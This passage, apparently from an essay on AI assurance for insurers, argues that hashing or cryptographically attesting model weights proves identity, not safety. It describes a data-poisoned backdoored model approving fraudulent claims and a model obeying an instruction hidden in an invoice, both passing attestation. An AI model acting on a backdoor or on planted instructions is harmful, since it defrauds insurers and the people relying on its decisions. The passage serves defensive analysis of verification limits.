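### A correct hash of a poisoned model

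If poisoned training data leaves a backdoor in a model and the provider unknowingly hashes the finished weights, every later attestation will correctly confirm that those weights produced the output, even when the model approves a fraudulent claim. A cryptographic proof will likewise show that the provider ran the poisoned model correctly. Xie and colleagues make the same point about software when they write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A model with no backdoor that follows an instruction hidden in an invoice would also pass these checks.

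Proof of identity would still make other evidence more useful. If the attested hashes cover the whole serving configuration and stay the same from March to September, the insurer knows that the configuration hasn't changed, which it couldn't know from the model name alone, and its March penetration test still describes the system in use. If a hash changes, the insurer knows that it must test again, although it can't tell from the hash whether the change was an improvement.

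Outside evaluators could also publish their findings with a hash of the weights they tested. A laboratory with access to the weights might scan them for simple backdoors, for example, and the insurer could then confirm that the same weights were deciding its claims, although the scan could have missed a backdoor.
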